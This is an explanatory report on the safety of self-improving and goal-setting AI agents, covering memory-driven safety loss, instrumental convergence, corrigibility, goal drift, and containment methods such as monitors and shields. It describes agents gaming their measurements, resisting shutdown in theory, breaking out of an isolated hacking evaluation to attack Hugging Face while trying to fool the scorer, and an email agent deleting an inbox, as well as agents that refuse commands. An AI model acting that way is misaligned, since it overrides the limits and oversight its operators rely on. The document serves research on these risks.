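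The case also shows that the theorem about realistic agents gives little protection to a system of this kind. A realistic agent predicts the effects of a change and judges them by its original objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then measures the result, so a modification that damages the measurement can pass as an improvement. Even Schmidhuber's proofs would not rule this out, as Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could still use the delusion box. The experiment produced one documented case, so it does not show how often self-improving systems do this.

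### Training on the model's own judgement

A model can also supply its own feedback. A common method, used in the self-questioning system R-Zero, is majority voting, which treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. Training then rewards agreement, which only sometimes indicates accuracy.

Suppose a model faces two questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It gets question A right 60% of the time and question B right 40% of the time. If it votes with nine answers, the majority is right about 73% of the time on A and 27% on B. Training therefore tends to push the model towards the right answer on A and the wrong one on B. If this continues until the model always gives the same answer, the results are:

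| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on question A | 60% | 100% |
| Correct on question B | 40% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two answers to a question agree | 52% | 100% |

The training measure has nearly doubled, but accuracy has not changed. If seven questions in ten resembled A, average accuracy would rise from 54% to 70%, so voting can produce real gains by making the model reliable on questions it already answered correctly more often than not. But it also entrenches the errors on the other three, and once the answers are unanimous, voting provides no further training signal.

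This helps explain why R-Zero's early gains reversed. As more of its questions became invalid, voting still produced an "answer" to each one.

Self-judgement does not always end in collapse, and the strict task filter in *Survive or Collapse* prevented it. In the example above, filtering out question B would leave only questions on which the vote is usually right. The danger is greatest when the same loop produces both the questions and the verdicts, because an error in one can then pass through the other.

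Voting also works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Jiang points out that a robot's movements have no such test, and that each physical attempt takes time and money to run and reset. Other systems therefore rely on a judge. Some image generators inspect their own pictures, and some agents that operate websites have a model check the final screen. The judge can make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both are the same model. A judge that sees only the final screen could also approve an order confirmation without noticing that the agent had deleted the customer's other orders.

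An agent that chooses its own goals can raise its success rate without improving at anything. The truck, for example, can set itself the goal of being wherever it already is and succeed every time. Jiang's definition of performance rules this out by measuring the agent on goals that its goal selector cannot influence, though the truck could still choose what to practise.

### Safety loss without a new objective

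Agents that learn from their own experience can become less safe even when humans choose every task. In these cases, the agent improves at what its tasks measure, while something the tasks don't measure gets worse.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended changes "misevolution". They observed some agents whose safety declined as they accumulated memories, and others that introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. They found problems even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. A flawed tool is a particular concern because the agent may reuse it in unrelated tasks.

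In a later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory. They tested agents built on seven language models without changing the models themselves. After each task, the agent wrote a short note summarising what had happened. For each new task, it added the three most relevant notes to its prompt.

All the notes came from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing household jobs in a simulator. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge how many they carried out. In a version of the experiment where the agents used a fixed collection of notes, the rate of harmful actions rose for every model on all three sets of tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

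In another version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. Harmful actions increased quickly, and no model returned to its original rate. To check whether longer prompts alone could cause this, the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out in a web browsing test.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
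|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the notes must account for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the notes have this effect because they all describe how to carry out a task, and a harmless task never gives the agent a reason to stop. A note on lighting a stove helps an agent cook, but it also helps with a request to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at once made unsafe behaviour more common, although each note was harmless on its own.

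Part of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. The researchers looked at why adding notes turned some safe responses into unsafe ones. In some cases, the notes had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly, so it could complete a task that it had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up at most 17% of the cases in the browsing test, but between 18% and 39% in the household test. An agent that is safe only because it lacks skill will become more dangerous as it improves, whether it learns from its own notes or from a better manual.

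Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. The agent became even less safe when it had notes on how it had carried out harmful requests. Notes on its refusals reduced this loss of safety, but also led it to refuse harmless requests.

The experiment is more informative about how agents like those on the island carry experience forward than about whether setting their own goals makes them less safe, because its tasks came from existing test collections. It also leaves open whether notes written or selected by a person would have the same effect. The agents' notes preserved useful techniques along with errors, and a collection of successes alone could teach an agent to continue when it should stop. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of gradual loss of safety among the risks for robots with memory and tools, where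 a failure that begins in the agent's notes can end in physical damage.

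## Would an agent seek power or resist correction whatever goals it set itself?

The owner of a truck that picks its own destinations cannot know in advance which ones it will pick. Some researchers argue that part of its behaviour is still predictable, because almost any destination gives the truck a reason to keep enough fuel and stay switched on. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that most final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

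### The argument for convergence

Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, gaining resources and information, improving one's own reasoning and keeping options open. Many of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve goals.

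The argument that an agent would seek power or resist correction whatever its goals does not assume a survival instinct. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so the task alone gives it a reason to keep running. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computing equipment to do it.

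Critics such as Yann LeCun have suspected that stories about power-seeking machines project human ambitions onto them. A mathematical argument would answer that criticism, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered one in 2016. In their model, an agent divides resources among separate regions of a world, and the resources it allocates at one step generate more at the next. An agent that cares about only one region can still find the others useful as a source of resources. Tarsney points out that this result depends on the specific rules of that world.

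### A theorem and a small case

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result, which a small example illustrates. Suppose the owner is about to switch the truck off. If the truck allows this, the only possible outcome is that it stays parked. If it remains on, it can end up permanently at the factory, at the loading bay or in the bottom left corner.

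If the values of the four outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore best with probability 3/4.

The same result follows without any probabilities. If the four outcomes are assigned the values 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, there are 24 possible orders, and in 18 of them the 1 falls on an outcome that requires the truck to stay on. Any four different values give the same count. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

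They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions R, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of being switched off is 0.5, the average value of a single outcome, while the power of staying on is 0.75, the average value of the best of three.

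The theorem's main consequence is for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose such an agent can reach at least three states where it could remain for ever. For any one of those states, most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere else. A robot may therefore pass through the centre of a room but will tend not to stay there. It cannot leave shutdown, however, so if it is best for the robot to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

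A tendency to keep options open is not always harmful. Turner and colleagues note that it would usually lead a robot to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase cannot be restored. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorem does not establish this. Their proofs cover agents that act optimally in a finite world, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no general reason to prefer actions that leave it more options.

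### Why the count may not predict behaviour

Real goals are not drawn at random. In the small case, six of the 24 orders favour shutdown, and a designer who wants a truck that switches off on request will try to produce one of those six. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives to seek power. Training that rewards deliveries might also produce a preference for staying on in far more than three cases out of four, because a truck that is switched off makes no deliveries.

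The count also ignores the cost of resisting. Suppose that staying on against the owner's wishes lowers the value of the final outcome by c, whether through wasted fuel or because the truck gives some weight to what its owner wants. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is still best is:

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

This probability is 50% at c = 0.25 and 27% at c = 0.5. Having more options partly offsets c. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability at c = 0.25 would rise from 50% to 74%.

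*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point by separating the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. The second does not follow from the first, because an agent has several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Most people, for example, don't give up sleep and friends to earn more money. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that agents will regard the disempowerment of all humanity as an acceptable sacrifice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare agents to nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

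This reply is stronger against the prediction of extinction than against predictions of milder power-seeking. Nation states stockpile weapons and spy on each other, and a truck that values its owner's wishes only slightly may still disable a switch when doing so takes little effort.

Other philosophers have questioned the mathematics. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not think power-seeking is among the goals that really are convergent. Tarsney also reports that David Thorstad examined the theorems from reinforcement learning and concluded that they do not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means for an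 action to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, however tiny, the truck has a reason to acquire almost everything.

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and instead uses decision trees, which combine an agent's choices with chance events and let the agent value the final outcomes in any way. The process that "randomly generates" goals must then treat all outcomes alike and rule out no pattern of values. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power.

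Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on how its goals are drawn at random. Suppose a truck must choose between two roads. The first offers a choice of two destinations. The second offers a choice of three, but half the time the truck breaks down there and ends up at a fourth place. If the values of these six places are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first road is better for about 58% of goals. If instead nearly every place is worthless and the truck very occasionally values one of them highly, the second road is better for about 67% of these goals, because four of the six places are on it.

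The difficulty disappears for an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever it valued, it would get the outcome it liked best, so no other position could be better for it. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This limits the argument's use for current systems but gives no reassurance about much more capable ones. Besides his conclusion, the argument for catastrophe requires that developers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency out, and that an agent that kept it would be powerful enough to do great harm. He takes no position on how much weight the whole argument deserves.

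### What changes when the agent sets its own goals

If a truck has a fixed goal, Turner's average over reward functions represents an observer's uncertainty about which goal that is. In the small case, one in four of the possible goals makes the truck prefer shutdown.

Now suppose the truck will choose its goal tomorrow but must decide today whether to allow the shutdown. It can only compare average values. Shutdown is worth 0.5, and staying on is worth 0.75 because the truck can take the best of three outcomes tomorrow. It therefore always stays on, rather than three times in four, and would give up as much as 0.25 in value to do so. An agent that does not yet know its future goals has a reason to keep its options open, which an agent with a known goal may lack.

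This holds only if the truck already cares about goals it has not adopted yet. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described judges the future by its present objective. If that objective is to complete today's delivery, the truck gives no weight to goals it might set later. If it is a lasting drive, such as visiting new cells or mastering new skills, every future goal serves that drive, and being switched off would stop the truck from pursuing it. Turner and colleagues mention a related finding from Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as complete the game.

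Letting an agent choose its own goals can also reduce its need for power. If the owner takes away most of the fuel, a truck with an assigned delivery may fail, whereas a truck that sets its own goals can pick a nearer cell. Whether it does so depends on the drive that guides its choice of goals. A truck that counts the goals it reaches has good reason to choose ones that use little fuel, while one that prefers difficult goals will soon have reason to seek more fuel.

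### Empowerment

Some researchers measure an agent's options without referring to goals at all. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that results from them:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

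In the small case, staying on has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and shutdown has an empowerment of log₂ 1, or 0. Empowerment depends on how much control the agent has over the outcome, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. If the truck stayed on but the wind determined where it finished, three outcomes would still be possible, but the truck's empowerment would be 0.

Unlike Turner's measure, empowerment doesn't depend on what the outcomes are worth, so a choice among three useless places also scores 1.58 bits. Turner and colleagues say their definition gives more intuitive results in some situations. The more important difference for safety is that a designer can use empowerment as an agent's drive. Such an agent would value staying switched on directly, and predicting this would require no argument about convergence.

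A designer can also measure people's empowerment. An owner with a working off switch can choose between two results, so the switch gives the owner 1 bit of empowerment, which is lost if the truck disables it. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimised a human's empowerment behaved as adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful.

### Goals that can be finished

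A goal condition changes the small case because it creates ties. Suppose each of the four outcomes has an even chance of satisfying the truck's goal, independently of the others. The possibilities are then:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only staying on can satisfy the goal | 44% |
| Only shutdown satisfies it | 6% |
| Both can, or neither can | 50% |

Half of these goals give the truck no preference between staying on and switching off, so an owner's request could decide. Among the other half, seven goals favour staying on for every one that favours switching off. A goal that gave each outcome a different score would always give the truck a preference.

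A goal that the agent can complete and set aside has the further advantage that it can stop giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Switching the agent off before the truck delivers its load would prevent the delivery. Switching it off afterwards would not affect the goal, provided that the goal does not also require it to stay at the factory and that it does not keep trying to raise its probability of having succeeded. A drive to visit new cells also runs out on a grid of ten cells, but may never run out in a large world. An agent with such a drive can therefore complete a long series of modest goals and still have a permanent reason to stay on.

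### Would it accept correction?

Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people change its goals or switch it off. An agent that often revises its goals might seem more corrigible than one with a single fixed goal, since it has less reason to protect any particular goal.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, makes a philosophical argument against the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this helps to achieve them. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If a self-driving truck drops its delivery goal, its later failure to deliver is not a failure to pursue a goal it still has. On this view, abandoning a goal need not be irrational at any moment.

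*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that developers will probably build agents with preferences that protect themselves from being changed. Like the realistic agent, these agents would judge a future change to their objective by their current objective, and so would have a reason to prevent it. Even if the paper is right, developers may still build agents that preserve their goals, so we can infer little from its argument about which kind of agent will be common.

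Even an agent that gives up its goals easily may resist changes to the drive behind them. Suppose the truck starts at t1 with nine cells left to visit. If the owner forbids the bottom left corner, the truck loses one of the nine visits. If the owner replaces its drive with a drive to stay parked, it loses all nine, judged by its current drive. The owner might see the truck accept a hundred changes of destination and wrongly conclude that it would accept a change of drive.

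The table shows which corrections four versions of the truck would have a reason to resist, assuming each version can predict a correction's effects.

| Truck | Owner changes its goal | Owner changes its drive | Owner switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned a delivery, not yet made | Yes | It has none | Yes |
| Assigned a delivery, already made | No | It has none | No |
| Fixed drive to visit new cells | Slight | Yes | Yes, while new cells remain |
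| Judges each moment by the objective it then has | Only if the new goal is harder to score on | Only if the new drive is harder to score on | Yes |

The last row is the hedonistic agent from the previous section, which resists being switched off because that ends its supply of reward.

An agent with a reason to resist correction will do so only if it notices the correction coming, is able to prevent it, and cares less about its owner's wishes than about what it would lose. It must also expect that nobody else will do the work. Turner's model leaves out anything that happens after shutdown, but a truck whose only goal is that a delivery gets made loses nothing by being switched off if its owner has a second truck that will make the same delivery. A system with no goals would have no such reasons to resist, which is part of the appeal of Yoshua Bengio's proposal for AI that is not an agent.

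### Do language-model agents hold on to their goals?

All these arguments concern agents that pursue an objective steadily, but language-model agents do not always do this. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time.

In one experiment, a language model managed investments for an imaginary firm called Apex Capital. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then received news reports and emails from staff and investors that pressed it towards a conflicting goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to change. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget it put into stocks that suited its assigned goal fell below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the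 maximum score of 1 means complete drift.

Four models from 2024 took part, with 20 runs for each condition. When the instructions merely stated the goal, every model drifted:

| Assigned goal | Pressure towards | Drift scores of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Profit | 0.25 to 0.37 |

The two models usually considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in all of them. Pressure worked best when a message appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into such models.

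A second test, closer to the question of power, checked for early signs that an agent might adopt an instrumental goal permanently. The agents' original goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to make money to help them do so, then return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. Longer periods of making money led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold. In general, agents were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

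Drift seems to come more from the agent imitating its own past behaviour than from forgetting. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first period with equally long filler text, drift was much lower in most cases. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift rose as the examples accumulated. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. An agent that keeps making money because its recent record is full of money-making has not necessarily come to value money, though the result may be the same for the fund's owner.

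Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, all the newer models stayed on the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the inherited record included 32 steps of an instrumental goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps.

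In one of their tests, the researchers let the agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The agents that kept pursuing profit may have been resisting the change, or they may not have noticed it, because the researchers edited the original instructions without sending a message about the change. Either way, an agent that keeps pursuing its old goal is hard to correct, even if it isn't defending that goal.

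These experiments used ten runs per condition, or five in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. There the agents were assigned the goal of treating insured patients first and faced pressure to treat the sickest first. A high drift score would mean that the agent was treating patients in the order most doctors would want, so sticking to an assigned goal is not good in itself. Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible, and that agents' inability to pursue goals over long periods currently limits the harm a deceptive one could do. By mid-2026, some agents were much more persistent than those in either study.

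### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*METR's Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

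Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not be used in the required way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of the evaluation and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore began large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack grew out of these. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked, an aim nobody had assigned them, rather than by stealing answers.

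OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead emphasises attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, though the two accounts overlap. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in a summary with the same title as METR's that the agents' written reasoning most often gave learning about the scorer as the reason, while other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access that the group could share.

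The simplest explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. They had to pass a test, so they wanted to satisfy the scorer. To do that they wanted to know how it worked, and for that they wanted access to places where they might find out. Each step is an instrumental goal in the service of the one before. Several findings fit this explanation:

- OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.
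- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their surroundings, and training reinforced this.

A classical planner can report failure, but these agents could not. Even those that already held the right flag kept going, because they were unsure that it would count. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so it would have counted, and the whole effort did not improve their scores.

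Some agents stopped considering their own tasks and worked to gain access and credentials for the group, which over-pursuit does not explain. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals among the causes. This resembles the inherited drift in the trading experiments, but on a much larger scale and with agents that could act on it.

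The incident supports the part of the convergence argument about seeking power but complicates the part about self-preservation. The agents sought access and credentials, which are forms of power, because these seemed useful for something else. But some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their task, and several ended their runs early to give the group information. An agent that valued its own survival above all would not have done this. Self-preservation is useful to an agent only while its goal depends on its survival, and these agents had hundreds of others to carry on the work.

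The case also doesn't show that agents with most goals would behave this way. These agents were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards, after training that had rewarded similar tricks. They appear to have tried to falsify their own records to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, nevertheless considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was one of METR's investigators but gives this as a personal view. A commenter on her essay suggests that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task.

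The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Their remit did not cover whether the agents under investigation would have done anything worse in other circumstances, so we can't tell from the evidence how far Cotra's comparison holds. Whether those agents wanted power or only a passing score is also less important, because Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion either way.

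## How can self-set goals be kept within limits?

OpenAI tried to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face by isolating them. Isolation is one of several limits that people can place on an agent that sets its own goals. Some limits apply before the agent adopts a goal, some while it pursues the goal, and some after it has finished.

### Restricting the choice of goals

An autotelic agent can only pick from the goals its generator produces, so a designer can rule out a goal by leaving it out of the generator. If the truck's generator lists every cell except the pond, the truck will never choose the pond as a destination. The truck may still drive through the pond to get from t2 to t4, the cells on either side, because that route takes two moves and the way around takes four. Restrictions of this kind are also hard to write when a language model proposes goals in ordinary sentences, because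 a goal like "Make the garden nicer" could mean planting flowers or cutting down the neighbour's tree.

A designer can instead influence which goals the agent prefers. Aha's group, which built the underwater vehicle described earlier, gave an agent called M-ARTUE three drives: to achieve the goals its operators set, to conserve resources and keep actions available, and to visit new states. The agent predicts the plan for each possible goal g and adds up how well that plan would serve each drive:

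score(g) = sum over drives of (urgency of the drive × how well the plan for g serves it)

M-ARTUE's drive to achieve an operator's goals becomes more urgent the longer it goes without achieving one, while its drive to explore starts high and fades. A truck built this way might explore in the morning and make its deliveries later. In simulated tests with Mars rovers, M-ARTUE did about as well as an earlier agent that relied on hand-written rules for choosing goals. However, weighting the drives doesn't rule out any goal, so a sufficiently attractive unexplored area can still outrank a delivery. M-ARTUE also rewards gathering resources and keeping options open, two of the instrumental goals that worry safety researchers.

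### Approval and filters

The owner could approve each goal before the truck adopts it. But an owner who approves goals one at a time can miss where the drive leads, as with the truck that saves the pond until last. The owner also has to be reachable and understand the proposal, and the capture-the-flag study found that people approve faulty specifications too readily.

An agent may also propose more goals than a person can review. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) suggest layers of oversight, in which a lightweight monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable supervisor. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 goals a day, five of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. A person then has about 24 goals to review each day instead of 1,000, but the monitor misses one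 harmful goal every two days on average.

Some systems already use a language model to filter goals, though mainly to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. An agent can find endless tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as slight variations on one it has mastered. To avoid these, *OMNI* (2023) uses a model trained on large amounts of human text to pick out tasks that people would find interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check after the system has generated a task. Because the model that writes tasks cannot process the whole archive of earlier ones at once, the system retrieves the most similar tasks and uses a model to judge whether the new one is interestingly different. This check takes advantage of models often being better at judging a solution than at producing one.

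An interesting goal can still be harmful. Crossing the pond would be new to the truck and unlike anything in its archive, so it might pass both checks. The survival rule in Habitats has a similar gap, since it ignores what a reward is for. A filter could also check for harm, but it would depend on a model that may miss the same harms as the model proposing the goals. Sheth and colleagues add that what a model rates as interesting may not match human values, and the system would then fill up with novel but misleading results.

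### Agents that refuse

An agent can also screen the goals that people give it. The "rebel agents" that Aha's group has studied might refuse a command because the task doesn't suit their abilities or conflicts with a built-in model of right and wrong. They could then recommend another goal and explain why. If the owner orders a delivery by the direct route and the truck detects a beaver in the pond, the truck could propose the detour.

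The group presented this mainly as a research direction, and expected that a refusal could raise or lower people's trust in the agent. A justified refusal and a harmful one use the same mechanism, so an agent with a badly chosen drive could use it to reject a correction. One precaution would be to let the agent refuse to start a task but never refuse an order to stop. Even this is not always safe, for example if the order comes while the truck is on a railway crossing.

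### Proving that goals are compatible

Formal verification can catch conflicts between goals that a person would miss. Bride (2019) describes GRAVITAS, a goal reasoning system built around a model checker, which is a program that searches the possible behaviours of a formal model for one with a given property. If the property is "the truck reaches the factory", the behaviour it finds can serve as the plan. When the agent generates a new goal, the model checker tests whether that goal conflicts with existing ones and selects a compatible set. It can also check whether the planning model could produce a plan that leads to an undesired event.

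Suppose the truck is at t1 with fuel for six moves and must end at the factory without entering the pond. It could visit either t2 or b1 on the way. Visiting both takes eight moves, so a model checker would show that the truck can adopt either new goal but not both. Someone reviewing the goals one at a time might approve both.

*GRAVITAS*, the journal article on the system, demonstrates the method in a simulated survey mission by an underwater vehicle, which gives little indication of how well the method would work in a less predictable setting. A proof about an agent's decisions also does not establish what happens when the agent acts on them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) makes this distinction, and its method verifies that an agent always tries to achieve its goals to the best of its knowledge and ability. A truck that mistakes the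 pond for a road could pass this verification and still drive into the water.

### Blocking actions with a shield

A rule can also limit an agent's actions whatever its current goal is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduces an algorithm that builds a "shield" from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield blocks actions that would violate the specification. It doesn't depend on how the agent learns or chooses its goals, so the same shield works for a planner, a reinforcement learner or a language model, provided that all their actions pass through it.

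For the truck, the specification is "never in the pond". Only three moves lead there: right from t2, left from t4 and up from b3. The shield blocks these and allows all others. A truck with a drive for novelty can then visit the other eight cells in any order, without the owner having to review its destinations. When only the pond remains unvisited, the truck may try to enter it, but the shield will block every attempt. If the shield records these attempts, the owner also learns something about the drive.

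Blocking the last move before the pond is not always enough. Suppose t2 is icy, and a truck that enters it may slide into the pond whatever it does next. The shield has to be built by working backwards:

1. Mark the forbidden states, here the pond.
2. Mark any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, here t2.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.
4. Block every action that might lead from an unmarked state to a marked one.

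The shield now keeps the truck out of t2 too, so it also blocks moving right from t1 and up from b2. If the truck starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one safe action.

Real vehicles don't move in cells. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses models written in a logic for continuous motion. From such a model, it derives a monitor that takes a state and a proposed action and returns true or false, along with a fallback policy. Suppose a truck is travelling towards the pond at speed v and wants to accelerate at rate A for a time T before the next check. If its brakes can slow it at rate B, it may accelerate only if its distance from the pond is at least:

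vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B)

At 10 metres per second, with A = 2, T = 1 and B = 5, the truck needs 25.4 metres. If the road is wet and B is really 4, it needs 29 metres. A monitor that uses the dry-road value, B = 5, would let the truck accelerate when it is 26 metres from the pond, and even with full braking afterwards the truck would end up three metres into the water. The proof would still be correct, because it applies to the truck in the model, where B is 5.

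The guarantee therefore covers only what somebody modelled and wrote down. "Never in the pond" doesn't stop the truck from parking at b3 while its oil runs into the water, and it doesn't protect a bird nesting at b5. According to the 2017 paper, a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Shielding also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments, so a safety limit does not always make an agent less capable. However, the actions in these experiments were far simpler than those of an agent that can run any program on a computer, where it may be hard to tell what a command will do.

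Aha's group combined a similar guarantee with goal reasoning. In its design for teams of vehicles, one program selects and changes the goals, while each vehicle runs a controller that satisfies a temporal-logic specification by construction. Before pursuing a goal, the controller checks conditions such as whether the vehicle has enough fuel. If a check fails, an aircraft might land or return to base. These rules stay the same however often the program changes the goals.

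A rule in a language model's prompt is much weaker than a shield. Sheth and colleagues cite a reported case involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that was managing a user's email. Its prompt included an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting, but when its working memory filled up, the software that condensed the conversation dropped this instruction. The agent then began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. A shield that held every deletion until the user confirmed it would have worked even after the model lost the instruction. Quantilizers and the fixed cost module in LeCun's design limit how an agent chooses, whereas a shield can stop an action after the agent has chosen it.

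### Verifiers, sandboxes and records

After the agent finishes, somebody has to check whether it succeeded and what else it did. A verifier that read the events directly, from a place the agent could not edit, would have been harder to fool than the juggling agent's own program or the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector. Such a verifier still checks only what it was designed to check. For example, Lean could confirm a proof but not whether the theorem was a useful exercise.

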